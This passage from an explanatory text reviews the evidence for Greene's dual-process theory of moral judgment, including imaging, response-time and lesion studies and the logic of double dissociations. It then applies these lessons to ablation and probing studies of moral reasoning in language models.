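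| "Working memory" areas are less active for personal dilemmas | Personal dilemmas engage controlled reasoning less | Reverse inference from reduced activity |
| People take longer to approve of personal harm than to reject it | Approval has to overcome an emotional response | Reverse inference from behaviour |
| The anterior cingulate is more active in difficult personal dilemmas | Two responses are in conflict | Reverse inference from activity |
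| The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is more active when people approve | Controlled reasoning produces the approval | Reverse inference from activity, plus a causal claim |
| A person approves of killing one to save several | The person reasoned in a utilitarian way | Reverse inference from behaviour |

The last step, from the verdict to the reasoning behind it, is easy to miss because it can look like a definition. Greene calls a judgment "characteristically utilitarian" if it approves of killing one person to save several, which describes only the verdict. Using the label to describe the reasoning requires an inference. According to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, that inference holds only if people decide in one of the theory's two ways, each way always favours the same answer, and nobody makes a mistake in applying it. For example, if half of a group approves of diverting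 the trolley, the whole group might be weighing outcomes, with half of them making errors.

The link between emotion and deontological judgment was also indirect. The 2001 study found more activity in "emotion" areas for personal dilemmas, whichever answer people gave, and most people rejected most of the personal acts. Stronger evidence for the link would be more activity when people reject such an act than when they approve of it, but *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* notes that the 2004 study reported no such result. Part of the posterior cingulate, one of the "emotion" areas from 2001, was actually more active when people gave the utilitarian answer. The 2004 paper acknowledged that this challenged the "overly simple view" that utilitarian judgments belong wholly to cognition and non-utilitarian ones wholly to emotion.

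### The response times

Response times seemed to offer independent support. In the second experiment of 2001, volunteers took longer to call a personal harm "appropriate" than "inappropriate", but showed no significant difference for other dilemmas. Greene and his colleagues had predicted this pattern and compared it to the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the green ink of the word "red" because they read the word automatically. Poldrack cited the response times as an example of how converging evidence can strengthen a reverse inference, to the extent that the claims about the behaviour are plausible.

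*A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (McGuire, Langdon and colleagues, 2009) examined each dilemma separately and found that a few of them produced the whole effect. Fewer than 5% of volunteers had approved of the proposed act in these cases. With those dilemmas removed, people were slower on personal dilemmas than on impersonal ones overall, but approving no longer took more time than disapproving.

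Suppose a volunteer judges 20 personal dilemmas. Ten pose a real conflict, and she approves of the harm in five and disapproves in five, taking 6 seconds each time. In the other ten, the harm has no good justification, and she disapproves in 3 seconds each time. Her average time is 6 seconds for approving and (5 × 6 + 10 × 3)/15 = 4 seconds for disapproving, even though the two take equally long in the dilemmas that pose a real conflict.

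Greene and his colleagues had checked for a different confound, that people might be slow to give an unpopular answer. They added dilemmas like the crying baby, where most people approve of the harm, and found that these approvals were slower than popular rejections of personal harm. But the popular rejections included the quick, easy ones, so this check had the same flaw.

In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) accepted that the effect was an artifact and called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work". Liane Young had already shown him a similar reanalysis. Poldrack could therefore no longer rely on the effect as converging evidence. The 2001 brain comparison had used the same mixture of dilemmas, so some of the activity for "personal" dilemmas came from cases with no serious utilitarian argument for the harmful action.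 Kahane and Shackel later showed five professional philosophers a set of dilemmas adapted from Greene's. The philosophers found a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option in only 48% of the personal dilemmas and 45% of the impersonal ones.

### Areas that do many things

In *The dual track theory of moral decision-making* (2011), Klein checked the cortical areas that Greene's group had identified against later imaging research. He concluded that none is specific to emotion or to cognition, because each is active in many different tasks of both kinds. In the previous section's terms, their selectivity is low, so their activity should barely change the odds that a volunteer was having an emotional response. Klein called the imaging evidence "an extremely weak test of the dual-track hypothesis".

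Researchers now usually discuss the 2001 "emotion" areas as part of the default mode network, a set of regions active when people rest or let their minds wander. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes a 2018 study by Sormaz and colleagues in which this network's activity during a working-memory task correlated with how detailed people's thoughts were, but not with their emotional tone. If that is right, personal dilemmas might activate the network because people imagine them in more detail.

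In a small follow-up to the 2001 study, five volunteers named the colours of emotional and neutral words, with some of the emotional words taken from the dilemmas. The emotional words produced no significant extra activity in the "emotion" areas. Greene and his colleagues used this to show that reading emotional words could not by itself explain the medial frontal result. This was a sensible check on framing, but it also means that these areas didn't respond detectably more to an ordinary kind of emotional material. A missing effect in five people is weak evidence, but it doesn't support calling these regions "emotion" areas.

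Klein also argued that different activity in two conditions is not strong evidence for two separate systems, because a single process can raise activity in some regions and lower it in others when its workload increases. He proposed that moral decisions draw on a common network for self-projection, the ability to imagine oneself in other situations and from other points of view. His proposal is itself partly a reverse inference, but it shows that the same scans are compatible with a theory that has no separate emotional and rational systems.

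### From brain data to ethics

In their 2001 paper, Greene and his colleagues wrote that their conclusions were descriptive and that they had not shown any judgment to be right or wrong. Greene later argued that the emotional origin of deontological judgments is a reason to distrust them, and that the research therefore favours utilitarianism. In 2009 the philosopher Selim Berker objected that the best version of this argument does not depend on the neuroscience. Its premises are that deontological judgments respond to features such as how close and personal a harm is, and that these features are morally irrelevant. It concludes that the judgments should be given little weight. Brain scans can't establish the second premise, because it is a moral judgment, and a deontologist may reject it.

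Psychology can still help with the first premise by showing which features people respond to, but surveys can show this without brain imaging. *On the Wrong Track* (Kahane, 2012) makes a related distinction between the factors that affect a judgment and the process that produces it. It could be true that people object to personal harm but false that they do so through an automatic emotional process, or the reverse.

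### Content and intuitiveness

Kahane's main objection, a psychological one, is that in the footbridge dilemma the deontological answer is also the one that comes to mind first for most people, while the utilitarian answer is counterintuitive. If approving of the push involves extra activity in cognitive control areas, the reason could be that the judgment is utilitarian or that it is counterintuitive. More footbridge-like dilemmas would not separate these explanations, because the utilitarian answer is counterintuitive in all of them.

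To separate the two, Kahane and colleagues added dilemmas in which the intuitive answer was the utilitarian one. They sorted the dilemmas using the immediate responses of 18 judges. Some of the new dilemmas asked whether to tell a lie to prevent harm. Most people think one obviously should, so the deontological answer, refusing to lie, is counterintuitive. Kant took a similar position in his 1797 essay.

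| Kind of dilemma | Utilitarian answer | Deontological answer |
|---|---|---|
| Killing one to save several | Kill (counterintuitive) | Refuse (intuitive) |
| Lying to prevent harm | Lie (intuitive) | Refuse (counterintuitive) |

Brain activity differed mainly by whether a judgment was intuitive or counterintuitive. Counterintuitive judgments, both utilitarian and deontological, were more difficult and involved more activity in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, while intuitive judgments of both kinds involved more activity in visual and premotor areas. If the differences had reflected the content of the judgments, brain activity for utilitarian judgments should have been similar in both rows. Kahane and colleagues concluded that the neural differences in such dilemmas come largely from how intuitive a judgment is, not from whether it is utilitarian or deontological.

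They also suggested, based on the cingulate activity, that counterintuitive judgments may involve emotional conflict. This is another reverse inference, with the usual weakness, but their main conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the same difference in activity appears whether the counterintuitive answer is utilitarian or deontological, then the difference is not a sign of utilitarian reasoning. The counterintuitive judgments were also harder, so the activity might reflect difficulty rather than counterintuitiveness.

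Kahane's second argument would apply even if controlled reasoning did produce the approvals. A utilitarian, who must maximise well-being, would conclude that we are *required* to push. But when researchers let people distinguish "permissible" from "required", most of those who accept pushing say only that it is permissible. Greene asked whether the act was "appropriate", which didn't separate the two. Kahane thinks these people are more likely to be weighing a duty to save lives against a duty not to kill, and deciding that the first can sometimes outweigh the second. They would be deliberating carefully and reaching the utilitarian's verdict, but without reasoning as utilitarians. He predicts that very few of them would approve of pushing the stranger to save just two people, though a utilitarian should.

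The same verdict can also come from caring less about harm. *Cold or calculating?*, another imaging study, found that people who tended to give counterintuitive utilitarian answers scored higher on "need for cognition", a liking for effortful thought, and on "psychoticism", a trait that involves low empathic concern. While giving those answers, people with higher psychoticism had lower activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex, an area linked to empathy and guilt. Need for cognition showed no such relationship. So someone who answers "appropriate" might have thought hard about the five lives or might not have been much troubled by the push. Brain activity alone would be a doubtful guide to which of these happened, but here a personality questionnaire supports the brain measure.

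### Where the dual-process theory stands

Greene's best answer to his critics is that the theory never depended on the personal/impersonal distinction, which he had always regarded as a first attempt. The theory could be right that two systems compete over the footbridge dilemma even if we don't know which feature of the dilemma triggers the emotion. He also points to evidence that doesn't rely on the flawed 2001 comparison. The prefrontal activity reported in 2004 came from a comparison within difficult personal dilemmas, and the theory had predicted it. People who have more working-memory capacity, or who enjoy effortful thought more, give more utilitarian answers. So do patients with certain kinds of frontal damage, as the next section describes.

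Greene's most direct reply was a 2008 experiment on cognitive load. Volunteers read high-conflict dilemmas while a stream of digits moved across the screen, and in the load condition they had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. The extra task slowed their utilitarian judgments but not their deontological ones. This is better evidence than a scan because the experimenters interfered with controlled processing and measured the effect on the judgments.

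Researchers also expected from the theory that the load would make people give fewer utilitarian answers, but it did not. Kahane's confound applies here as well. If controlled processing is needed to reach any counterintuitive judgment, a distracting task should slow the utilitarian answer to a footbridge-like dilemma whether or not utilitarian reasoning produced it. Greene's group correctly predicted the prefrontal activity, but Kahane's account leads one to expect it too, so it hardly favours one account over the other.

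Later behavioural results are mixed at best. Tinghög and colleagues tested more than 1,400 people and found that neither cognitive load nor time pressure changed how often they gave the utilitarian answer. Bago and De Neys asked people for an immediate answer and then a considered one. Both answers were utilitarian in about 74% of cases, and people switched from the deontological answer to the utilitarian one in about 11%. So when the considered answer was utilitarian, the immediate answer had been too roughly 87% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that slow reasoning usually has to correct a fast deontological response.

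Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from some results. Trémolière and Bonnefon found that cognitive load reduced approval of killing one person to save five, but not of killing one to save 500. This fits the theory if approving is easier when many lives are at stake. Gawronski and Beer pointed out that, in the same data, the number of lives saved affected approval only under load or time pressure. They argued that people under pressure had become more willing to approve, the reverse of what the theory implies.

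*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a review by the psychologists Philip Quinlan and Dale Cohen, concludes that very little convincing evidence supports the dual-process theory. They complain that the theory's defenders have explained away too many unexpected results. In 2010, for example, Shenhav and Greene found that people with a stronger utilitarian tendency had more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, which nobody had predicted. They found no such pattern in the dorsolateral areas that the theory had emphasised. Shenhav and Greene offered several explanations after the fact. Quinlan and Cohen ask what pattern of data all the theory's supporters would accept as refuting it.

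Cohen helped develop a rival theory, in which a single process compares the value of the options, so the review is not neutral. Proponents of the dual-process theory have meanwhile extended it, proposing that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex combines emotional responses and explicit rules into an overall judgment. The theory is still influential, but even on a generous reading, the evidence concerns a narrow range of dilemmas in which killing one person would save others. Kahane calls the version limited to these dilemmas "modest", and knows of no serious evidence that utilitarian judgments in other areas of morality depend on controlled processing.

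### One contrast, several differences

The original comparison between personal and impersonal dilemmas varied several things at once. The personal dilemmas involved direct physical harm to identifiable people, were longer and more complex, and more often described acts that almost everyone rejects. In the footbridge-like cases, the deontological answer was also the intuitive one. Greene's group first labeled the resulting difference in brain activity emotional and later used it in a theory of deontological and utilitarian judgment. But any of the other differences between the dilemmas might have produced some or all of it.

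If a researcher runs the same two sets of dilemmas through a language model and subtracts one set's average activation from the other's, the resulting direction will have the same problem. It might track duty, physical violence, the length of the text or the answer that most people would give. To find out which, she would need dilemmas in which these properties vary independently, such as short, nonviolent cases where following the duty is the unpopular choice.

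## Lesions and the logic of dissociation

A scan can show that a brain area is active while someone judges a dilemma, but the activity might be a by-product that doesn't affect the verdict. Lesions, which are areas of damaged tissue, help test this. If people who have lost an area judge differently from everyone else, the area probably contributed something. Researchers who ablate parts of a language model rely on the same reasoning. It is harder to determine what the missing part contributed, and neuropsychologists have argued about how to do that since the 1950s.

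### Three patterns of damage

Suppose psychologists give patients two tests. In the rule test, patients say whether an act breaks a stated rule. In the outcome test, they say which of two plans leaves more people alive. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Rule test | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 95% | 95% |
| Patient A | 50% | 48% |
| Patient B | 94% | 45% |
| Patient C | 40% | 93% |

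Patient A does badly on both tests, which is an association. Patient B does badly on only one, which is a single dissociation. Patient C does badly on only the other, so B and C together form a double dissociation.

An association is weak evidence that the two tests share a component, because one injury often damages neighbouring areas that do unrelated things. Patient B's scores suggest that the tests use different components, but the outcome test may just be harder. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a person with a damaged knee, who may walk normally but be unable to run, even though both use the knee.

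The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called this kind of result a resource artefact. Davies explains the reasoning in *Double Dissociation*. Suppose both tests draw on a single resource, such as concentration, and healthy people have 100 units of it. The rule test takes 40 units and the outcome test takes 80. An injury that leaves 60 units would produce scores like patient B's. No injury to this resource could produce patient C's scores, because anyone with enough for the outcome test also has enough for the rule test.

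The argument doesn't depend on these thresholds. Suppose a person's scores on the rule and outcome tests depend only on how much of the resource they have, and neither score falls as that amount increases. B beats C on the rule test, so B must have more of the resource. B should then score at least as high as C on the outcome test. But C beats B on that test, so damage to a single resource can't explain both patients.

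This works only if each patient outscores the other on one of the tests. Shallice showed that it isn't enough for one patient to do better on rules than on outcomes and the other to do the reverse. Suppose the rule score stays at 90% until an injury destroys half of the resource, then drops to 10%, while the outcome score falls by one point for every 1% destroyed. A patient who has lost 40% of the resource scores 90% on rules and 60% on outcomes. One who has lost 80% scores 10% on rules and 20% on outcomes. Each patient does better on a different test, but their injuries differ only in severity.

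Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that a single process can produce even a double dissociation. The proof above assumed that more of the resource never lowers either score. That assumption fails if patients differ only in how readily they say "yes", and the right answer is always "no" on one test and always "yes" on the other. A patient who says "yes" too readily fails the first test and passes the second, and a patient who is too reluctant does the reverse.

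Dunn and Kirsner therefore recommend looking for a stronger pattern, which they call a reversed association. In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij define it as two findings, that both scores rise in one comparison and that one score rises while the other falls in another comparison. A shared resource can produce only the first finding, and readiness to say "yes" can produce only the second. No single process can produce both if each score only ever rises or only ever falls as that process gets stronger.

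Even then, the second process may depend entirely on the first. In Kadlec and van Rooij's counterexample, one process contributes p to a test score and another contributes −p². Their sum, p − p², rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on the other test keeps rising with p, the two scores will rise together at first and then move in opposite directions, although p determines both.

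### Double dissociations without separate modules

Psychologists have often taken a double dissociation as evidence of separate modules, components that work fairly independently of each other. Davies argues that this is an inference to the best available explanation, and that its strength depends on the rival theories. In his example, the dominant theory of memory in the 1960s held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. The patient HM, who had lost parts of both temporal lobes, fitted this theory because he could repeat a normal string of digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. The patient KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material normally. When Shallice heard about KF, he told his colleague that such a patient was theoretically impossible. Together, the two cases shifted support towards theories in which information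 can enter long-term memory without passing through the short-term store.

KF's scores were strong evidence because the leading theory ruled them out. Many other theories without separate modules for the two tasks would allow a double dissociation. In *How Much Can We Learn From Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Someone who knew nothing about anatomy might conclude that people digest the two foods in separate systems. Chater also shows that two tasks can doubly dissociate even if they normally use the same components, because the backup strategies people use after an injury may work for one task but not the other. Most people stand up and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. With an injured right hand, they can still pick fruit with the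 left, but can't write. With injured legs, they can write from a chair, but can't reach the fruit.

Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) gives an example from an artificial neural network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. According to Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, the network learned 40 words, using 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds. Extra "clean-up" units helped it settle on a word's exact meaning. Concrete words, such as "bed", had more features of meaning than abstract words, such as "loss".

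When Plaut removed connections leading from the letter units, the network mostly lost abstract words. When he removed connections to the clean-up units for meaning, it mostly lost concrete words. Two patients show a similar double dissociation. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. In the network, every word used both sets of connections, but concrete words, which have richer meanings, gained more from the clean-up units, while abstract words depended more on the direct route from the letters. A psychologist who saw only the network's scores might have wrongly inferred a separate module for each kind of word.

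Bullinaria thinks this result is less surprising than Plaut's title suggests. The two lesion sites do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so in his view the only disagreement is over whether to call them modules. But Malharin and colleagues point out that random damage to either site alone could also produce either deficit. They tested this in a simpler network with only two sets of units, one for letters and one for meanings. They trained ten versions, copied each ten times to make 100 simulated patients, and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the connections from letters to meanings. Most copies then did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words.

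Their criterion was lenient, since any copy with a larger error on one kind of word counted as having a selective deficit. Random variation will make the error larger on one kind of word in some copies and on the other kind in others. Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* similarly attributes the apparent double dissociations in its single-mechanism network to the tails of a bell curve. A researcher who damages a network a hundred times and reports the two most lopsided results may find a double dissociation that reflects only chance. Bullinaria adds that small networks are especially prone to these chance results, because removing one unit can have a large effect. In his simulations, such double dissociations disappeared as the networks grew and spread their processing over more units.

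### Patients with ventromedial damage

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007) is the best-known lesion study of moral judgment. Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. This area, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, is important for social emotions. The patients had largely normal intelligence, but relatives' reports and clinical interviews indicated that they had lost much of their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Koenigs and colleagues compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage in other brain areas.

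Everyone judged 50 scenarios adapted from Greene's set. The patients' verdicts were normal on the 18 non-moral scenarios and the 11 impersonal ones, and differed only on some of the 21 personal dilemmas. In eight "low-conflict" dilemmas, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, all the patients rejected the act, like almost everyone else. In the 13 "high-conflict" dilemmas, such as the crying baby, the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. If 40% of healthy people approved of an act, an odds ratio of 4.7 would correspond to about 76% of patients approving.

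Greene counts this result as support for the dual-process theory because the patients lack the emotional response that normally makes people object to the harm. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes the opposite reading, in which the damage should have made utilitarian verdicts rarer because it affected a region that Greene had linked to utilitarian control.

Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, object to the word "utilitarian". Koenigs and colleagues had sorted the personal dilemmas by how much healthy people disagreed and how long they took to answer, but those measures don't establish what the dilemmas were about. Five philosophers classified the scenarios for Kahane and Shackel and found a clear choice between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian option in only eight of the 13 high-conflict dilemmas. They also found such a choice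 in two of the low-conflict dilemmas, which the patients had answered normally.

In their published reply, Koenigs and colleagues reanalysed their data using the philosophers' classification. In the 15 scenarios with a utilitarian option, the patients chose it 71% of the time, compared with 51% for healthy people and 49% for the other brain-damaged group. In nine scenarios that set self-interest against duty, the figures were 6%, 2% and 10%. These results are a good answer to the complaint about classification. They also make it unlikely that the patients found high-conflict dilemmas too hard, which is one version of the resource objection and is suggested by the longer time healthy people take over them. If difficulty had made the patients' answers more random, their approval rate should have stayed near 50%.

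The evidence that the change was selective is weaker. A rise in approval from 51% to 71% multiplies the odds by about 2.4. Multiplying the odds by the same amount in the self-interest scenarios would take healthy people's 2% to about 5%, which is close to the patients' 6%. So the patients might have become more willing to approve of harmful acts in general, with the effect visible only where opinion was already divided. Their normal verdicts on impersonal dilemmas count against this, but a study with six patients could easily miss a moderate difference.

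Even with better classification, inferring a person's reasoning from the verdict remains a problem, as it was in the imaging studies. Koenigs and colleagues themselves suggest that the patients, lacking an emotional reaction, rely on explicit norms they have learned, some of which forbid harming people and others of which favour the greatest total welfare. A person who applies "save as many as you can" as a learned norm may not be weighing the outcomes of the particular case. Kahane and Shackel doubt this explanation because approving of the killings violates familiar norms about harm.

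Other findings about similar patients are mixed. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of lesion studies, reports that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage tend to judge acts by their results and neglect the agent's intentions, including in cases of accidental and attempted harm. This seems consequentialist, but the review also suggests that these patients have trouble foreseeing the future impact of their own actions, which would make them poor at weighing outcomes. In the Ultimatum Game, where rejecting an offer of money leaves both players with nothing, they reject unfair offers unusually often, whereas a consistent utilitarian would usually accept. Koenigs and colleagues attribute these rejections to poorly controlled anger.

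Damage elsewhere can have the opposite effect on verdicts. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to both hippocampi, which are important for memory and for imagining scenes, approved of utilitarian options less often than healthy people and showed stronger emotional arousal during the task. Together, the two patient groups don't establish a double dissociation between utilitarian and deontological reasoning, because both lesions changed the same measure, the rate of approval, in opposite directions. A single process that determines how bad a harmful act seems could explain both results if one lesion weakened it and the other strengthened it.

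### Lesions in a microprocessor and in language models

Nobody has an independent description of how people reach moral verdicts, so these inferences can't be checked against one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still ran.

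Removing some transistors made no difference, and removing others stopped every game, but some transistors were necessary for exactly one game. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and another needed only for Space Invaders meet the usual standard for a double dissociation, even though the chip has no part dedicated to playing either game. Its transistors perform elementary operations, such as steps in adding two numbers, and the games differ in which of these operations they use.

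The same could happen with moral prompts. If removing a component disrupts a model's verdicts about promises but not its verdicts about deaths, the component might apply a duty, or it might help the model work out who said what to whom, which matters more in stories about promises. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies of neural networks find a component with a causal effect and treat that as an explanation, without saying what operation the component performs.

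AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied lesion methods to language models. Neuroscientists locate a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues made the same comparison in 18 models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 items long. They ranked each model's units by how reliably they were more active for sentences, and treated the top 1% as its language network. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units, that is about 1,300 units.

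They then ablated these language-selective units in ten models. Before the ablation, every model continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". The examples they print from after the ablation are gibberish, and one model mostly repeated the word "fool". As a control, they separately ablated three random sets of equally many units from the rest of each model, which left the continuations almost unchanged. On three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding, ablating 0.125% of units lowered scores by an average of 0.8 standard deviations if the units were language-selective and 0.1 if they were random.

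The random control shows that the number of units removed was not the only cause of the damage, but not that the units' selectivity for language caused it. Units that respond strongly to sentences may also have unusually large activations or many downstream connections, and removing such units might do damage whatever they encode. A stricter control would ablate units matched on those properties but selective for something else.

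AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units specialised for demanding reasoning by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They looked for units specialised for understanding other people's beliefs by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They expected ablating the reasoning units to hurt performance most on difficult mathematics questions, but found this in only three of ten models. Ablating the belief units had a specific effect in four of ten. The method, which worked consistently for language, was therefore inconsistent for the abilities that moral judgment is more likely to involve.

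People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. A language model receives every task in words, so once it can't understand sentences, it can't do anything else either, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge. Even the language result, then, isn't a dissociation between language and thought. An ablation that ruins a model's moral verdicts may likewise have damaged its ability to understand text.

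### What a moral dissociation in a model would require

A researcher looking for separate deontological and consequentialist processing would need tests that measure how verdicts respond to rules and outcomes. Counting "deontological" and "utilitarian" verdicts isn't enough, because if every deontological answer is a refusal and every utilitarian answer is an approval, a change in the model's readiness to say "yes" could look like a double dissociation. The researcher can avoid this by including cases where the rule requires acting and cases where refusing leads to the better outcome.

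For the heater letter, she could write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. One pair might ask the model either to state that the heater passed or to leave the test out of the letter, with the customer equally likely to buy the heater in both versions. This varies whether the letter breaks a rule against false statements. Another pair might vary how many people a faulty heater would injure. She could then measure how much each change shifts the log-odds of refusal (the logarithm of the odds), which, unlike a probability, has no upper limit to hide an effect. With invented numbers, a double dissociation would look like this:

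| | Shift from the rule change | Shift from the outcome change |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Component X ablated | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Component Y ablated | 1.9 | 0.1 |

She should choose X and Y using one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. Otherwise, she may select components whose effects were extreme only by chance. Ablating each component to several degrees would show whether the pattern depends on the severity of the damage. She should also ablate matched components and check that the model can still say who did what in each prompt. Other parts of the model sometimes compensate for the loss, in which case an ablation will understate what X or Y normally contributes. The same requirements apply to the double dissociation that Shi reports between rule and consequence framing in a language model, which a later section examines.

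If her result passed all these checks, it would be good evidence that rule information and outcome information affect the verdict through different components. It would not show that the model has two ways of reasoning, because a single process could produce the whole table. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are R + O plus a constant, where R is the weight the model gives to breaking the rule and O is the weight it gives to the injuries. Ablating X removes R, and ablating Y removes O. This model always adds up considerations, which neither an exceptionless rule against lying nor a pure calculation of welfare would do with these two weights.

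She could test for an exceptionless rule by looking only at the prompts that ask for a lie. If such a rule settles these cases, ablating X should make the number of injuries start to matter, because the rule would no longer override it. If the model adds R and O, the number should matter equally before and after the ablation.

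## Probes and labelled neurons

Researchers often choose a component to ablate because a probe could read moral information from it, or because an automatic system has given it a moral-sounding description. Probes and descriptions both come from observing the model as it runs, so by themselves they can show at most that the model registers something, and researchers still have to find out what it registers.

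### Five datasets and six models

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) used probes to test whether language models represent moral theories separately or reduce them all to a single scale from acceptable to unacceptable. They used ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios in five subsets, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, and turned every item into a question with two possible answers, A and B.

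| Subset | What the prompt contains | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | A scenario with an excuse | Should this scenario occur? |
| Utilitarianism | Two scenarios, one more pleasant than the other | Which is preferable? |
| Virtue | A behaviour and a character trait | Does this behaviour reflect this trait? |
| Justice | One scenario | Is this scenario just? |
| Commonsense | One scenario | Is this morally acceptable? |

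They gave these prompts to six models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). At each layer they recorded the activations h at the last token of the prompt, and they trained a separate probe for each subset. Every probe has the form

P(label = 1) = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are learned from the training items and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

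In Llama-3.3-70B, the virtue probe reached 95% accuracy and the utilitarianism probe 84%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model encodes character more readily than outcomes. But the virtue probe may have scored higher just because matching "cowardly" to someone who runs away is easier than comparing two situations.

They then tested each probe, about two thirds of the way through the layers, on the other four subsets. They reasoned that if the model had only one scale of acceptability, every probe should transfer about equally well. Transfer was very uneven. The deontology probe was right on 67% of virtue items, while the commonsense probe was right on 51% of justice items, which is about chance. They concluded that the model does not reduce ethics to a single good-or-bad dimension.

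Another explanation for the results in the table may be that the labels mean different things. When a virtue item pairs a coward with the trait "cowardly", the correct answer is "yes", although cowardice is bad. A probe that measured acceptability perfectly would therefore do poorly on virtue items, even if the model had no other moral scale. The 67% figure should also be compared with a baseline. If four in five virtue items were mismatches, a probe that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time.

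The probe's failure to transfer from commonsense to justice is better evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion, because items in both subsets involve evaluating a single scenario. But a probe that relied on the typical wording of the commonsense items would also fail on justice items. Xu and colleagues argue that surface cues would transfer uniformly, which is true only of cues that all five subsets share.

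The probes stayed confident when they failed. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a probe's confidence and its accuracy, exceeded 0.4 in some transfers. For example, a probe that is 91% confident on average and right 51% of the time has a gap of 0.40. Xu and colleagues take this overconfidence as a sign that the theories share features inside the model. They add that it reflects how probes decode activations and doesn't directly measure the model's own uncertainty. A linear probe is confident whenever w · h + b is far from zero, which can happen with texts unlike any in its training data. So a score of 0.97 from a deontology probe on the refusal to write the heater letter would not show that the probe was suited to such a case.

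### When two probes disagree

Xu and colleagues also asked whether conflict between theories inside a model makes its answers less stable. For each scenario they took the deontology probe's output p_d and the utilitarianism probe's output p_u. They defined a probe's confidence as c = 2|p − 0.5| and the conflict between the two probes as

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u).

If p_d is 0.95 and p_u is 0.10, the conflict is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. If p_u is 0.45 instead, the second probe's output is close to 0.5, and the conflict drops to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

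They sampled scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores and had the model answer each one ten times, at a setting that makes its answers more random. The entropy of the ten answers is 0 if they are all the same and 1 if they split evenly between A and B. Higher conflict went with higher entropy in all three models for which they report this test, with correlations of 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B.

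Correlations of this size account for 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy. Leaving out the middle half of the scenarios also tends to inflate a correlation. When the researchers retrained the Llama probes on resampled data, the conflict scores correlated at about 0.76, but the sets of scenarios with the least conflict overlapped by only about 29%.

These results could reflect a conflict between duty and welfare in the model, or they could reflect difficulty, since a confusing scenario might make both the probes and the answers erratic. Xu and colleagues say that their preliminary analysis points to difficulty and that they have not yet controlled for it.

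The labels may also make the probes hard to compare. The utilitarianism probe learned to predict whether the first of two scenarios is more pleasant. It still produces a number when a prompt contains only one scenario, but it is unclear how that number relates to welfare. The deontology probe's output is similarly unclear when a prompt contains two scenarios. A large gap between the probes may therefore have nothing to do with a disagreement between moral theories.

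### Two tests that the probes failed

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran further checks, and the results count against their original interpretation. When they rephrased the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the old and new versions correlated only weakly. Steering the models along the probes' directions shifted the models' preference for option A or option B but did not make their ethical answers more accurate. Xu and colleagues give no figures for either test.

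The steering result makes sense if the probes had partly learned which letter was coming. At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to choose between A and B, so the activations there probably contain information about the choice. In the utilitarianism subset, the label is the position of the pleasant scenario, first or second. The failed steering removes a reason for thinking that these directions had anything to do with moral judgment. It doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information a probe detects, since the direction that best separates two groups may differ from the one the model uses.

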